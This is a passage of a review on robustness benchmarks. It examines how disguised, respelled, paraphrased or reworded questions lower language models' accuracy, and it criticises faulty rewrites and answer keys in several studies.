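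The 52% measures how much less often a user would get a correct answer, not whether Claude could have decoded the text or solved the problem. Because the published chart groups refusals with failed answers, it does not show Claude's accuracy on the problems it attempted.

That explanation rarely applies to the open models, but some ran into the length limit. Golikov and colleagues stopped responses at 32,000 tokens and counted the unfinished ones as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron 7B averaged 27,000 tokens per response and got nothing right. An average so close to the limit suggests that many responses were cut off. The limit explains less of Qwen3's failure on the column layout. Its responses there averaged 13,000 tokens, so at most about 40% of them can have reached the limit, but nearly all of its responses were wrong.

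Decoding a disguised problem at length may also make the mathematics harder. Golikov and colleagues tested this by putting several undisguised problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All five open models became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew. In the models whose attention they measured, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems and their solutions. Text produced while decoding could interfere in the same way, although the experiment does not show how much of the accuracy lost to disguises is due to this.

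### Respelled linguistics puzzles

Reversible obfuscation is a limited test of memorization because once a model has decoded an AIME problem, it has the original text and can use any solution it learned in training. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang et al., 2025) avoids this problem by changing the spelling of a language without supplying the key.

The study started with 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new examples. The puzzles require no knowledge of the language, but a model that already knows Welsh can translate a Welsh sentence without inferring the rules.

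Respelling is meant to remove this advantage while keeping the reasoning the same, but simply shuffling the letters could destroy the pattern the solver is looking for. In Turkish, for example, the suffix for "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. A valid respelling can exchange one pair of vowels for another but must keep each pair together. Khouja and colleagues wrote such rules by hand for every puzzle and made up to six versions of each. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the puzzles.

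The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles, and none scored above 48% on the respelled ones. Several checks suggest that knowledge of the languages accounts for part of the difference:

- With the information needed to solve the puzzles removed, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the respelled ones. It could produce the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales" from knowledge alone.
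- The loss was especially large for some widely spoken languages, at 59 points for a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle and 57 for an Italian one. On the harder levels, puzzles in languages with more speakers tended to lose more.
- Scores also fell on five puzzles that the competition had not yet published online, from 25% to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and from 16% to 9% for GPT-4o. The models cannot have memorized the answers to these puzzles, but they may have known the languages.

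Khouja and colleagues also tested whether awkward tokens caused the loss, using a multilingual model, Aya 23 35B. With normal tokens, it scored 8.7% on the original puzzles and 5.0% on the respelled ones. When they forced every character to be a separate token, the scores were 5.3% and 3.5%. Smaller tokens removed much of the original puzzles' advantage without helping with the respelled ones, which fits the idea that familiar tokens help a model use what it knows of a language. However, the scores are very low, and the software failed more often to process responses in the altered formats.

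In the newer *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted evidence instead of changing the spelling. They removed one example from each of 53 puzzles from the same competition, choosing where possible the only one that contained a word needed for an answer. They told GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write "N/A" if the remaining examples were insufficient, but the models rarely did. Gemini's average score fell only from 73% to 66%, and GPT-5.4's from 43% to 41%.

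Average scores can hide the effect of deleting an example, because most questions in a puzzle did not depend on it. But on 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on an altered version it had labelled unsolvable as on the original. It may have memorized the puzzle, learned the language in training, or inferred the missing word from related forms, and Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to know which. Its score rose in seven of the 21 cases, possibly by chance, since they ran each version only once.

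### Trivia in riddles

The trivia benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues disguises the meaning of a question. Each of its 256 plain questions has three indirect versions, which Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted and seven undergraduates checked and corrected. For "Who invented the telephone?", the versions work as follows:

- Indirect names replace the telephone with a description, such as the ability to converse audibly over long distances.
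- Distractors add plausible wrong answers, such as Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla, to the indirect description.
- Overload buries the question in background about the period and its other inventions.

The plain questions average 12 tokens, and the three indirect versions average 42, 62 and 116. The table gives the percentage of exact matches when the prompt contained no solved examples and no request to reason step by step. DeepSeek R1's figures come from a sample of 100.

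| Model | Plain | Indirect names | Distractors | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 46.5 | 25.8 | 30.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9 | 36.7 | 26.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.7 | 43.1 | 29.8 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.3 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.3 | 42.3 | 28.5 | 33.9 |

Every model did worst with distractors, even though the overloaded questions were nearly twice as long. As in the arithmetic experiments, length alone does not determine how much accuracy falls. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on most of the riddles it had drafted. It had the original question when it wrote them, and turning a question into a riddle is easier than solving the riddle.

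The losses are large, but the rewrites do not reliably preserve the meaning of the original questions. The Canberra question that turned into one about population is one faulty example. Another is an overloaded version of "Who wrote the novel *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*?", which describes the author and then mentions "her contemporary, Anita Loos". Loos is the correct answer, but the wording implies that she is someone other than the author, so a careful reader would rule her out. A third question asks for the real first name of Bruce Willis, who was born Walter. One version says that the actor had one name and that the other part sounds like Walter, then asks for "his first name". "Bruce" is a reasonable reply to that version, but it is wrong according to the answer key.

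Some of the false information is deliberate, because Ghosh and colleagues instructed Gemini to include incorrect facts that might seem plausible in the overloaded versions. A description with false details may fit nobody, in which case a model has to guess which details to ignore. Ghosh and colleagues report strong agreement between two annotators, but the annotators compared each rewrite with the original question and its answer. They did not have to answer the rewrite without seeing these, and the study has no scores for people who did.

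### Logic puzzles in other words

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh et al., 2026) introduces LogiQAte, a benchmark of four kinds of questions. Its 1,108 questions include both direct and rewritten versions. The logic questions ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and the rewrites restate the premises with extra negations and conditions. The rewritten family puzzles replace a relation such as "brother" with a chain of relations. The rewritten number series replace digits with planet names or codes, and the rewritten direction puzzles add detours that cancel out.

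Without solved examples in the prompt, the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the four tasks, was 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The table gives the underlying percentages, with the two levels of family rewrites averaged.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 86 to 74 | 98 to 56 | 92 to 68 |
| Families | 57 to 32 | 52 to 45.5 | 69 to 50 |
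| Number series | 24 to 4 | 77 to 60 | 60 to 57 |
| Directions | 29 to 14 | 64 to 44 | 62 to 45 |
| Average loss in points | 18 | 21 | 16 |

GPT-5 lost more points than GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the largest relative drop mainly because its baselines on two tasks were so low that losing 15 or 20 points removed most of its correct answers. Its number series results are also doubtful, because the published tables list identical scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on that task in all six conditions.

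Some baseline scores look too low to reflect ability alone. GPT-5 answered only 52% of the direct family puzzles correctly, but 73% when the prompt included solved examples. Responses had to match an accepted answer exactly, and one of the accepted answers is "5.83 km away, North-East", so a model that correctly replied "√34 km to the northeast" would score zero.

### Whether the logic rewrites are equivalent

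Borah and colleagues describe every rewrite as logically equivalent to its original, but some of their examples are not. Two annotators checked the rewrites, and a theorem prover (a program that verifies logical deductions) also checked the logic questions.

One substitution replaces "A is the brother of B" with "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B". These mean the same thing only if the sister-in-law is married to B's brother, and she could instead be the sister of B's spouse. The list of substitutions also allows "father's grandson" to replace both "son" and "nephew", so the phrase alone doesn't show which was meant. Such substitutions lose information, though other statements in the puzzle may resolve the ambiguity.

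In the logic task, the rewrite of "Humans are mammals" denies a conditional statement, namely that if anything exists which is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. To deny "if P, then Q" is to assert P and deny Q, so the new sentence means

∃*x* ¬Animal(*x*) ∧ ∀*x* (Human(*x*) → Mammal(*x*))

It still implies that humans are mammals, but it adds that at least one thing is not an animal. The two statements are therefore not equivalent, though the addition is harmless here.

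The number series raise a different problem. The strongest version replaces digits with MD5 hashes, which are 32-character codes that look random and don't reflect the order of the numbers, so a solver can't work out the series from the hashes alone. The solver must either look up the hashes in a table, which the published example includes in the prompt, or remember the hashes of single digits, so the puzzle tests lookup or memory. The examples of milder codes also contain errors. Borah and colleagues turn 2, 4, 6 and 8 into Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, but in their key Jupiter stands for 5 and Saturn for 6.

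They also publish one GPT-5 error from each task, with the model's explanation.

| Puzzle | What the rewrite did | Marked answer | GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a video game in the top ten? | Made selling a million copies necessary for a place, when it had been sufficient | True | False |
| How is a boy related to V? | Replaced "grandfather" with a phrase that means V's father | Brother | Son |
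| When do two walkers first meet? | Left out that they set off in opposite directions | 3 km | 4 km |
| Which number is missing from a series? | Replaced two numbers with hashes | 31 | 141 |

In the first three, GPT-5's answer is a sensible reading of the rewritten text. The family puzzle is the clearest case. In the original, V points to "the son of only son of my grandfather", who is V's brother. In the rewrite, the boy is the son of the only son of "my great-grandfather's only grandson". That grandson is V's father, whose only son is V, so the boy is V's son. Borah and colleagues blame the model for assuming that V is an only son, but in the rewritten puzzle he is one.

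The fourth answer is a real mistake, though GPT-5 made it after working out the disguised problem. It decoded the hashes, found the pattern and stated that the missing number was 31, then answered with the number that would follow the end of the series. Four selected examples cannot establish how many of the rewrites are faulty, but they show that the checks missed serious errors. The published losses are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much logical disguise lowers accuracy.

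### From lower accuracy to a lack of understanding

Borah and colleagues conclude that current models "parse questions without deep understanding", and Golikov and colleagues that models' reasoning is often overfitted to standard presentation. Many papers on obfuscation make a similar argument:

1. The rewrite has the same correct answer as the direct question.
2. Anyone who understood the direct question would also answer the rewrite correctly.
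3. The model answers the rewrite correctly less often.
4. The model therefore did not understand the direct question.

The claim that obfuscation leaves the correct answer unchanged is well supported for the disguised AIME problems, which a program can convert back to the originals, and for the respelled linguistics puzzles, which experts checked. It is false for some of the riddles and logic puzzles. If the correct answer has changed, a model that understands the new question should give a different answer, and the resulting drop in its score shows only that the answer key is wrong.

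Measured accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, but the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 consists mostly of refusals, and the drop for Nemotron 7B probably includes many unfinished answers. Exact-match scoring may also have rejected some correct answers to the riddles and logic puzzles.

The weakest step is the assumption that understanding would survive the disguise, because decoding is extra work. If a model decodes a share *d* of the problems correctly and solves a share *s* of those it has decoded, its accuracy on the disguised problems is roughly

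*A*₁ = *d* × *s*

Suppose a model correctly decodes 60% of obfuscated problems and solves 90% of those, the same rate as for direct problems. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 54%, although its mathematics is as good as before. The share of problems decoded correctly, *d*, can be low even when each decoding step is easy. A problem of 300 characters may need 300 correct steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the model recovers the whole text only 5% of the time. If each succeeds 99.9% of the time, it does so 74% of the time. Many errors would be harmless, since a reader can correct a misspelled word, but a wrong digit in a mathematics problem can change the answer.

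#### How people do on disguised questions

People may slow down or make mistakes too. Golikov and colleagues call their disguises "cognitively trivial" for someone with pen, paper and the rules, but they did not test anyone. Copying several hundred characters out of a zigzag grid is simple in principle, but most people would be slow and make occasional errors.

Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 university-educated adults who spoke only English to an original or a respelled version of one of six easier puzzles. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. The evidence that respelling lowers people's scores is moderate, with *p*-values of 0.041 and 0.059 in two analyses. Very few participants could have known the original languages, so being unable to recognize them probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The respelled words may have looked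 stranger and discouraged people, who also tended to spend less time on the respelled puzzles.

The comparison with models depends on which of the study's figures is used. On the same six puzzles, the average model's score fell from 27.8% to 15.0% in one analysis, more than twice the human loss in points. In another, models fell from 45% to 37%, and reasoning models lost about as much as people did. In relative terms, people lost 26% of their score, while models lost 46% in the first analysis and about 19% in the second. Khouja and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the whole drop in models to their knowledge of the original languages. A lower score on the respelled puzzles also doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because people scored lower on them too.

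LogiQAte seems to offer a stronger contrast, since two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both the direct and the rewritten questions. However, two people are a very small sample, and a 99% score is hard to reconcile with rewrites whose marked answers do not follow from the text. For example, someone who worked only from the rewritten family puzzle should have been marked wrong.

#### What the argument gets right

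Defenders of the argument can rightly point out that decoding is easy compared with AIME mathematics, so a model that can do the mathematics but cannot read a word backwards has a strange gap in its abilities. The gap matters to anyone whose text is damaged or badly laid out, but it is a gap in handling characters. GPT-4 succeeded with numbers after failing with letters, which shows that a model can have one ability without the other.

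The argument is more convincing when the rewrite only changes the words. Part of understanding "father" is knowing that a father's father is a grandfather, so a model that can use one phrase and not the other seems to lack part of that understanding. Such rewrites also need very little decoding. A fair test would use short, plainly equivalent wordings, such as a paraphrase, or "Bob is shorter than Ann" for "Ann is taller than Bob". Brittlebench's paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, a much smaller drop than the riddles seem to show.

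There is also good evidence for the more limited conclusion that a score on familiar questions can overstate a particular skill. The linguistics puzzles are supposed to measure how well a model infers rules from examples, but knowledge of Welsh or Japanese raises the score without any inference. Still, a model that translates a Welsh sentence correctly because it knows Welsh understands the sentence at least as well as one that has just worked out the grammar, so the answers to the original puzzles are not a sign of poor understanding.

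Attempts to measure reliance on memory directly have given contradictory results. Borah and colleagues used a model's confidence in the least likely words of a text to estimate whether the model was trained on that text. A score of 50% is no better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting the family puzzles raised the score from at most 60% to as much as 82%, which they interpret as greater reliance on memory. But the rewrites were new, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them. Ghosh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first study, applied the same method to the same model and found that their riddles lowered the score.

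GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% across the 13 ways of disguising the text, which is strong evidence that its success at AIME does not depend on the usual layout. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model that had memorized a published solution could still use it after decoding the problem.

A tester can measure decoding separately by asking the model, in another run, to write out the recovered question without answering it. Software can compare the result with the original character by character for a cipher or a grid, but a person has to judge whether the plain version of a riddle has the same meaning. If the model cannot recover the question, its wrong answer is little evidence of how well it knows the subject. If it recovers the question correctly and reliably answers the direct version but still gets the disguised version wrong, the more likely causes are interference from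 the long decoding, a lapse in the final answer, or knowledge that it can use only when the question is worded familiarly.

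## Model capability and reasoning effort

Some of the losses described so far seem to be weaknesses of small or old models, but the evidence is mixed. In FramingQA, the larger model in each family followed a suggested answer less often. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on disguised competition problems, while two open models lost about half. In the economics study, however, reasoning models lost about as many points as the others. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the models differ in many ways besides capability. Jiang and Zhai's October 2026 study of ordering tasks offers a cleaner test by varying the reasoning effort of a single model on questions that can be made as hard as needed.

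### An ordering task of adjustable size

Jiang and Zhai wrote a program that puts *n* people in a line and describes each pair of neighbours, as in "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Cat". It shuffles the *n* − 1 statements and asks a yes/no question about the two people at the ends of the line. Half the correct answers are yes, so random guessing scores 50%. There are 200 problems at each of nine sizes, with the number of names doubling from 4 to 1,024.

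For each problem, the program also creates a matched version by inverting the wording of some statements ("Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy") and shuffling the statements again. Both versions have the same correct answer because the line and the question don't change, and the program computes the answer from the line.

The task can be solved without a long chain of reasoning because the people at the ends each appear in only one statement. If "Amy is in front of Bob" is the only statement that mentions Amy, she is first. Mistakes on long lists may therefore come from failing to find or read one statement rather than from losing track of a thousand steps.

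Each matched pair has one of three outcomes. Let *R* be the share of pairs with both answers right, *D* the share with both wrong, and *U* the share with exactly one right, which are the discordant pairs. Then

*R* + *D* + *U* = 1

mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2

The accuracies on the two versions, *A*₀ and *A*₁, only limit these shares to a range. *R* must lie between max(0, *A*₀ + *A*₁ − 1) and min(*A*₀, *A*₁). GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% and 72.0%, so it could have answered both versions correctly in 42% to 70% of pairs. It did so in 54.6%.

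The table gives percentages over all nine sizes. The GPT-5 models used minimal reasoning effort, and the Qwen models had reasoning switched off. The last column shows how often a model changed its answer when it received the original prompt twice.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Both right | Both wrong | One right | Changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
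| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 12.6 | 27.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 12.6 | 32.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 8.9 | 27.9 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 24.1 | 42.7 | 35.2 |

The drop in accuracy does not consistently shrink or grow with model capability. Qwen3.5 9B lost only 2.3 points, but its accuracy started barely above chance and had little room to fall. GPT-5 lost 7.0 points, more than twice as many as the older GPT-4.1. The share of discordant pairs is more informative here and is much smaller for the two strongest models.

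GPT-5-mini's answers changed correctness in 592 pairs (32.9%), with 278 going from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic is 35² / 592 = 2.1, well short of significance, so there is no sign that rewriting changed its average accuracy. Most of the instability appears without rewriting, since its answers to identical prompts differed 24.9% of the time. Rewriting added about eight percentage points, similar to the increase for the five other models.

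Accuracy depends on both the number of names and the vocabulary. GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly in 97.0% of pairs with four names and 56.8% with 1,024. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, partly because it answered yes to 78% of the questions. Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy on that version rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. A ranking of models by robustness on one pair of words may therefore not hold for another.

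### Four levels of reasoning effort

Jiang and Zhai then gave GPT-5.4 the same prompts at four levels of reasoning effort. "Same answer" is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave both versions the same answer, right or wrong. The last column gives the average number of reasoning tokens for the original and the rewritten version.

| Names | Effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Same answer | Reasoning tokens |
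|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 | None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 0 / 0 |
| | Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 1,014 / 1,545 |
| | Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 1,641 / 2,718 |
| | High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2,052 / 3,455 |
| 2,048 | None | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 0 / 0 |
| | Low | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 3,623 / 910 |
| | Medium | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 | 10,230 / 7,412 |
| | High | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 15,130 / 16,641 |

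For problems with up to 1,024 names, reasoning nearly eliminates sensitivity to wording. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 1.6% of pairs, compared with 1.2% when it received the identical prompt twice. Most of the gain came from about the first thousand tokens. Going from medium to high effort added about 400 tokens per original problem and raised accuracy by half a point. The rewritten problems also took 50% to 70% more reasoning than the originals, a difference that accuracy does not measure.

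With 2,048 names, accuracy at high effort fell from 94.0% on the original version to 65.0% on the rewritten one. The model gave the same answer to both versions in 67% of pairs. Together, these figures imply that about 62 of the 200 pairs went from right to wrong and only four went from wrong to right. No answer hit the token limit. At low effort the model gave matching answers more often, in 82.5% of pairs, but much of that agreement came from getting both versions wrong, and its accuracy on the rewritten version was close to chance.

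Length may explain the collapse at 2,048 names, but the rewriting method also changed. For the smaller sizes, the program turned around a block of statements from the back of the line. With 2,048 names, it gave every statement an even chance of being turned around, so the rewrites were scattered along the whole line. Scattering alone makes the task harder. On the smaller problems, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 82.6% when the rewrites came in a block and 74.9% when they were scattered. Jiang and Zhai don't report scattered rewrites at high effort for the smaller sizes, so the near-perfect scores apply to the easier kind of rewriting, and the cause of the collapse is unknown. Testing 1,024 names with scattered rewrites at high effort would help separate the effects of length and scattering.

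Reasoning models can also fail by using up their token budget before they finish answering. With reasoning on and a budget of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5 27B got 100.0% of the original problems and 99.6% of the rewritten ones right when it finished. Its accuracy was 87.0% and 79.1% when unfinished answers were counted as wrong. The rewritten wording lowered accuracy mainly by making the model exceed its budget more often.

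### Larger and newer models

Ordinary paraphrases are a less artificial test. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and used two automatic filters to remove paraphrases that had changed the meaning. They tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, including six sizes of Qwen3. The table gives percentages for Qwen3 on GSM8K without long reasoning. "Conflicting answers" is the share of questions on which the model's answers differed between wordings.

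| Parameters | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7 | 58.3 | 47.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1 | 77.4 | 31.7 |
| 4 billion | 90.8 | 85.6 | 23.1 |
| 8 billion | 93.2 | 87.0 | 20.8 |
| 14 billion | 94.6 | 89.0 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 94.2 | 88.9 | 16.5 |

Larger models answered much more consistently across paraphrases, but the average loss of accuracy stayed between four and six points at every size. Faulty paraphrases could explain this, since they would cause errors in strong and weak models alike. Human annotators agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset, so some faulty paraphrases may have remained. The majority answer across a question's paraphrases, which one bad paraphrase rarely changes, was at most 2.3 points less accurate than the answer to the original. The constant loss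 is therefore weak evidence that larger models are just as vulnerable to paraphrasing as smaller ones.

Tests of models from mid-2026 are harder to find. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Lyu and colleagues broke 620 science problems into conversations of 3 to 13 steps and altered one step. Replacing scientific terms with equivalent or alternative ones lowered the success rate by an average of about 3.4 percentage points early in the conversation and 9.6 points late in it. Changing units or scales lowered it by 3.7 points early and 10.9 points late. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late change leaves fewer chances to notice and correct an error.

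Their results do not show steady improvement from one model to the next. Averaged over four changes to how the problem is stated, Claude Opus 5 lost 4.3 points, GPT-5.5 lost 11.2 and GPT-5.6 lost 11.9. One of the four changes removes a condition the problem needs, so these averages reflect more than rewording. Claude Opus 5 was also the automatic grader, but it did not know which model had written an answer, and human graders had to agree before an answer counted as correct. A higher baseline did not guarantee a smaller loss. When a step contained a false scientific premise, GPT-5.6 fell 31.1 points from a baseline of 96.4%, while Claude Opus 5 fell 16.9 from 89.1%.

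A 2025 study of one open model family found that prompts written to get past refusals reduced accuracy, and that the loss did not shrink as model size increased. A May 2026 study of such prompts found mean relative accuracy losses of 30–40% in Claude Haiku 4.5, but 0–25% in Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking.

The strongest public models of December 2026 are newer than most of the models in these studies. Jiang and Zhai tested models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, so their results at 2,048 names come from a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

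### Predicting which correct answers survive

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes an offshoot of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a prize competition for models. Entrants predict whether a model will still correctly answer a problem that it originally solved after the problem is rewritten, and they may use the model's internal states to do so. In the published examples, rephrasing one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typos to another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues chose these examples to show that such failures exist, so the figures are not typical losses.

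*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a November 2026 entry by Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, predicts that answers to easier problems will survive. To measure difficulty, they recorded how many tokens Qwen3.5-4B wrote when solving 497 olympiad problems. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that estimates this number from a model's internal states while it reads a problem, before it writes anything.

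The labels come from seven kinds of rewriting. If *a*₀ is a model's accuracy on the original problem and *a*ₖ its accuracy on rewrites of kind *k*, the relevant quantity is the worst drop:

Δ = maxₖ (*a*₀ − *a*ₖ)

An answer counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and as fragile if Δ is at least 0.25. The probe was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases from four small open models. Always making the same prediction for a given model was right in 18, and using only the length of the problem was right in 24. On a hidden set of 14 cases, the probe was right in ten and constant predictions were right in nine.

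This result is promising but rests on very little data. Ishraq and colleagues chose the rule "easier means more robust" after looking at the same 34 cases, and the relation reversed on a second set of mathematics problems. Predicting the labels may also mostly mean predicting whether a model notices a contradiction, rather than how sensitive it is to wording. Six of the seven kinds of rewriting preserve the answer, but the seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that no solution exists. In a sample of olympiad problems, that kind most often decided the label, while surface changes such as typos rarely did.

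Whenever two models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, including those for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. This suggests the label depends more on the problem than on the model, at least among these open models. This work includes no comparable test of the leading commercial models because the method needs access to their internal states.

### Three claims about improvement

The claim that stronger models lose less accuracy has moderate support, mostly from comparisons within a model family. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that prompt sensitivity falls steadily as models in a series get larger. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites results for the 2023 Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion. The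 evidence is weaker between generations, since GPT-5 lost more than GPT-4.1 on ordering, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 nearly tied in science.

There is better evidence that more reasoning recovers accuracy while using more tokens, because the GPT-5.4 experiment changed only the reasoning effort. This applies to tasks that a model can solve by working through the text, but reasoning cannot supply a fact the model lacks. On SimpleQA, Qwen3 32B answered 4.2% of the original questions correctly without long reasoning and 3.8% with it, on slightly different sets of questions. Reasoning may not repair damaged text either. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in thinking mode, the largest loss among the frontier configurations tested, even though its accuracy on clean text was almost the same as in standard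 mode. Each score came from only 100 questions, so the ranking is uncertain, but a loss of that size is a reason not to assume that reasoning always helps.

The third claim, that answers become stable across wordings, has the least support. GPT-5.4 came close to stable answers on ordering problems of up to 1,024 names, but only with one style of rewriting. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) compared logic problems with equivalent reformulations and found that, in every model tested, answers changed about 20 percentage points more often than random variation would explain. Telling the models the rules of equivalence did not fix this. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues argue in *LPDS* (2026) that testing a random selection of equivalent variants can overstate robustness, and show that accuracy falls as the variants become harder.

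Training can reduce a model's random inconsistency more than its sensitivity to wording. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5 9B with rewards for correct answers on ordering problems that used other relation words, then tested it on "in front of" and "behind". Its accuracy on the original version rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, matching the untrained 27B model. The share of answers that changed when the identical prompt ran again fell from 35.2% to 6.3%, but the share that changed when the statements were turned around fell only from 42.7% to 26.7%, so wording accounted for far more of the remaining inconsistency.
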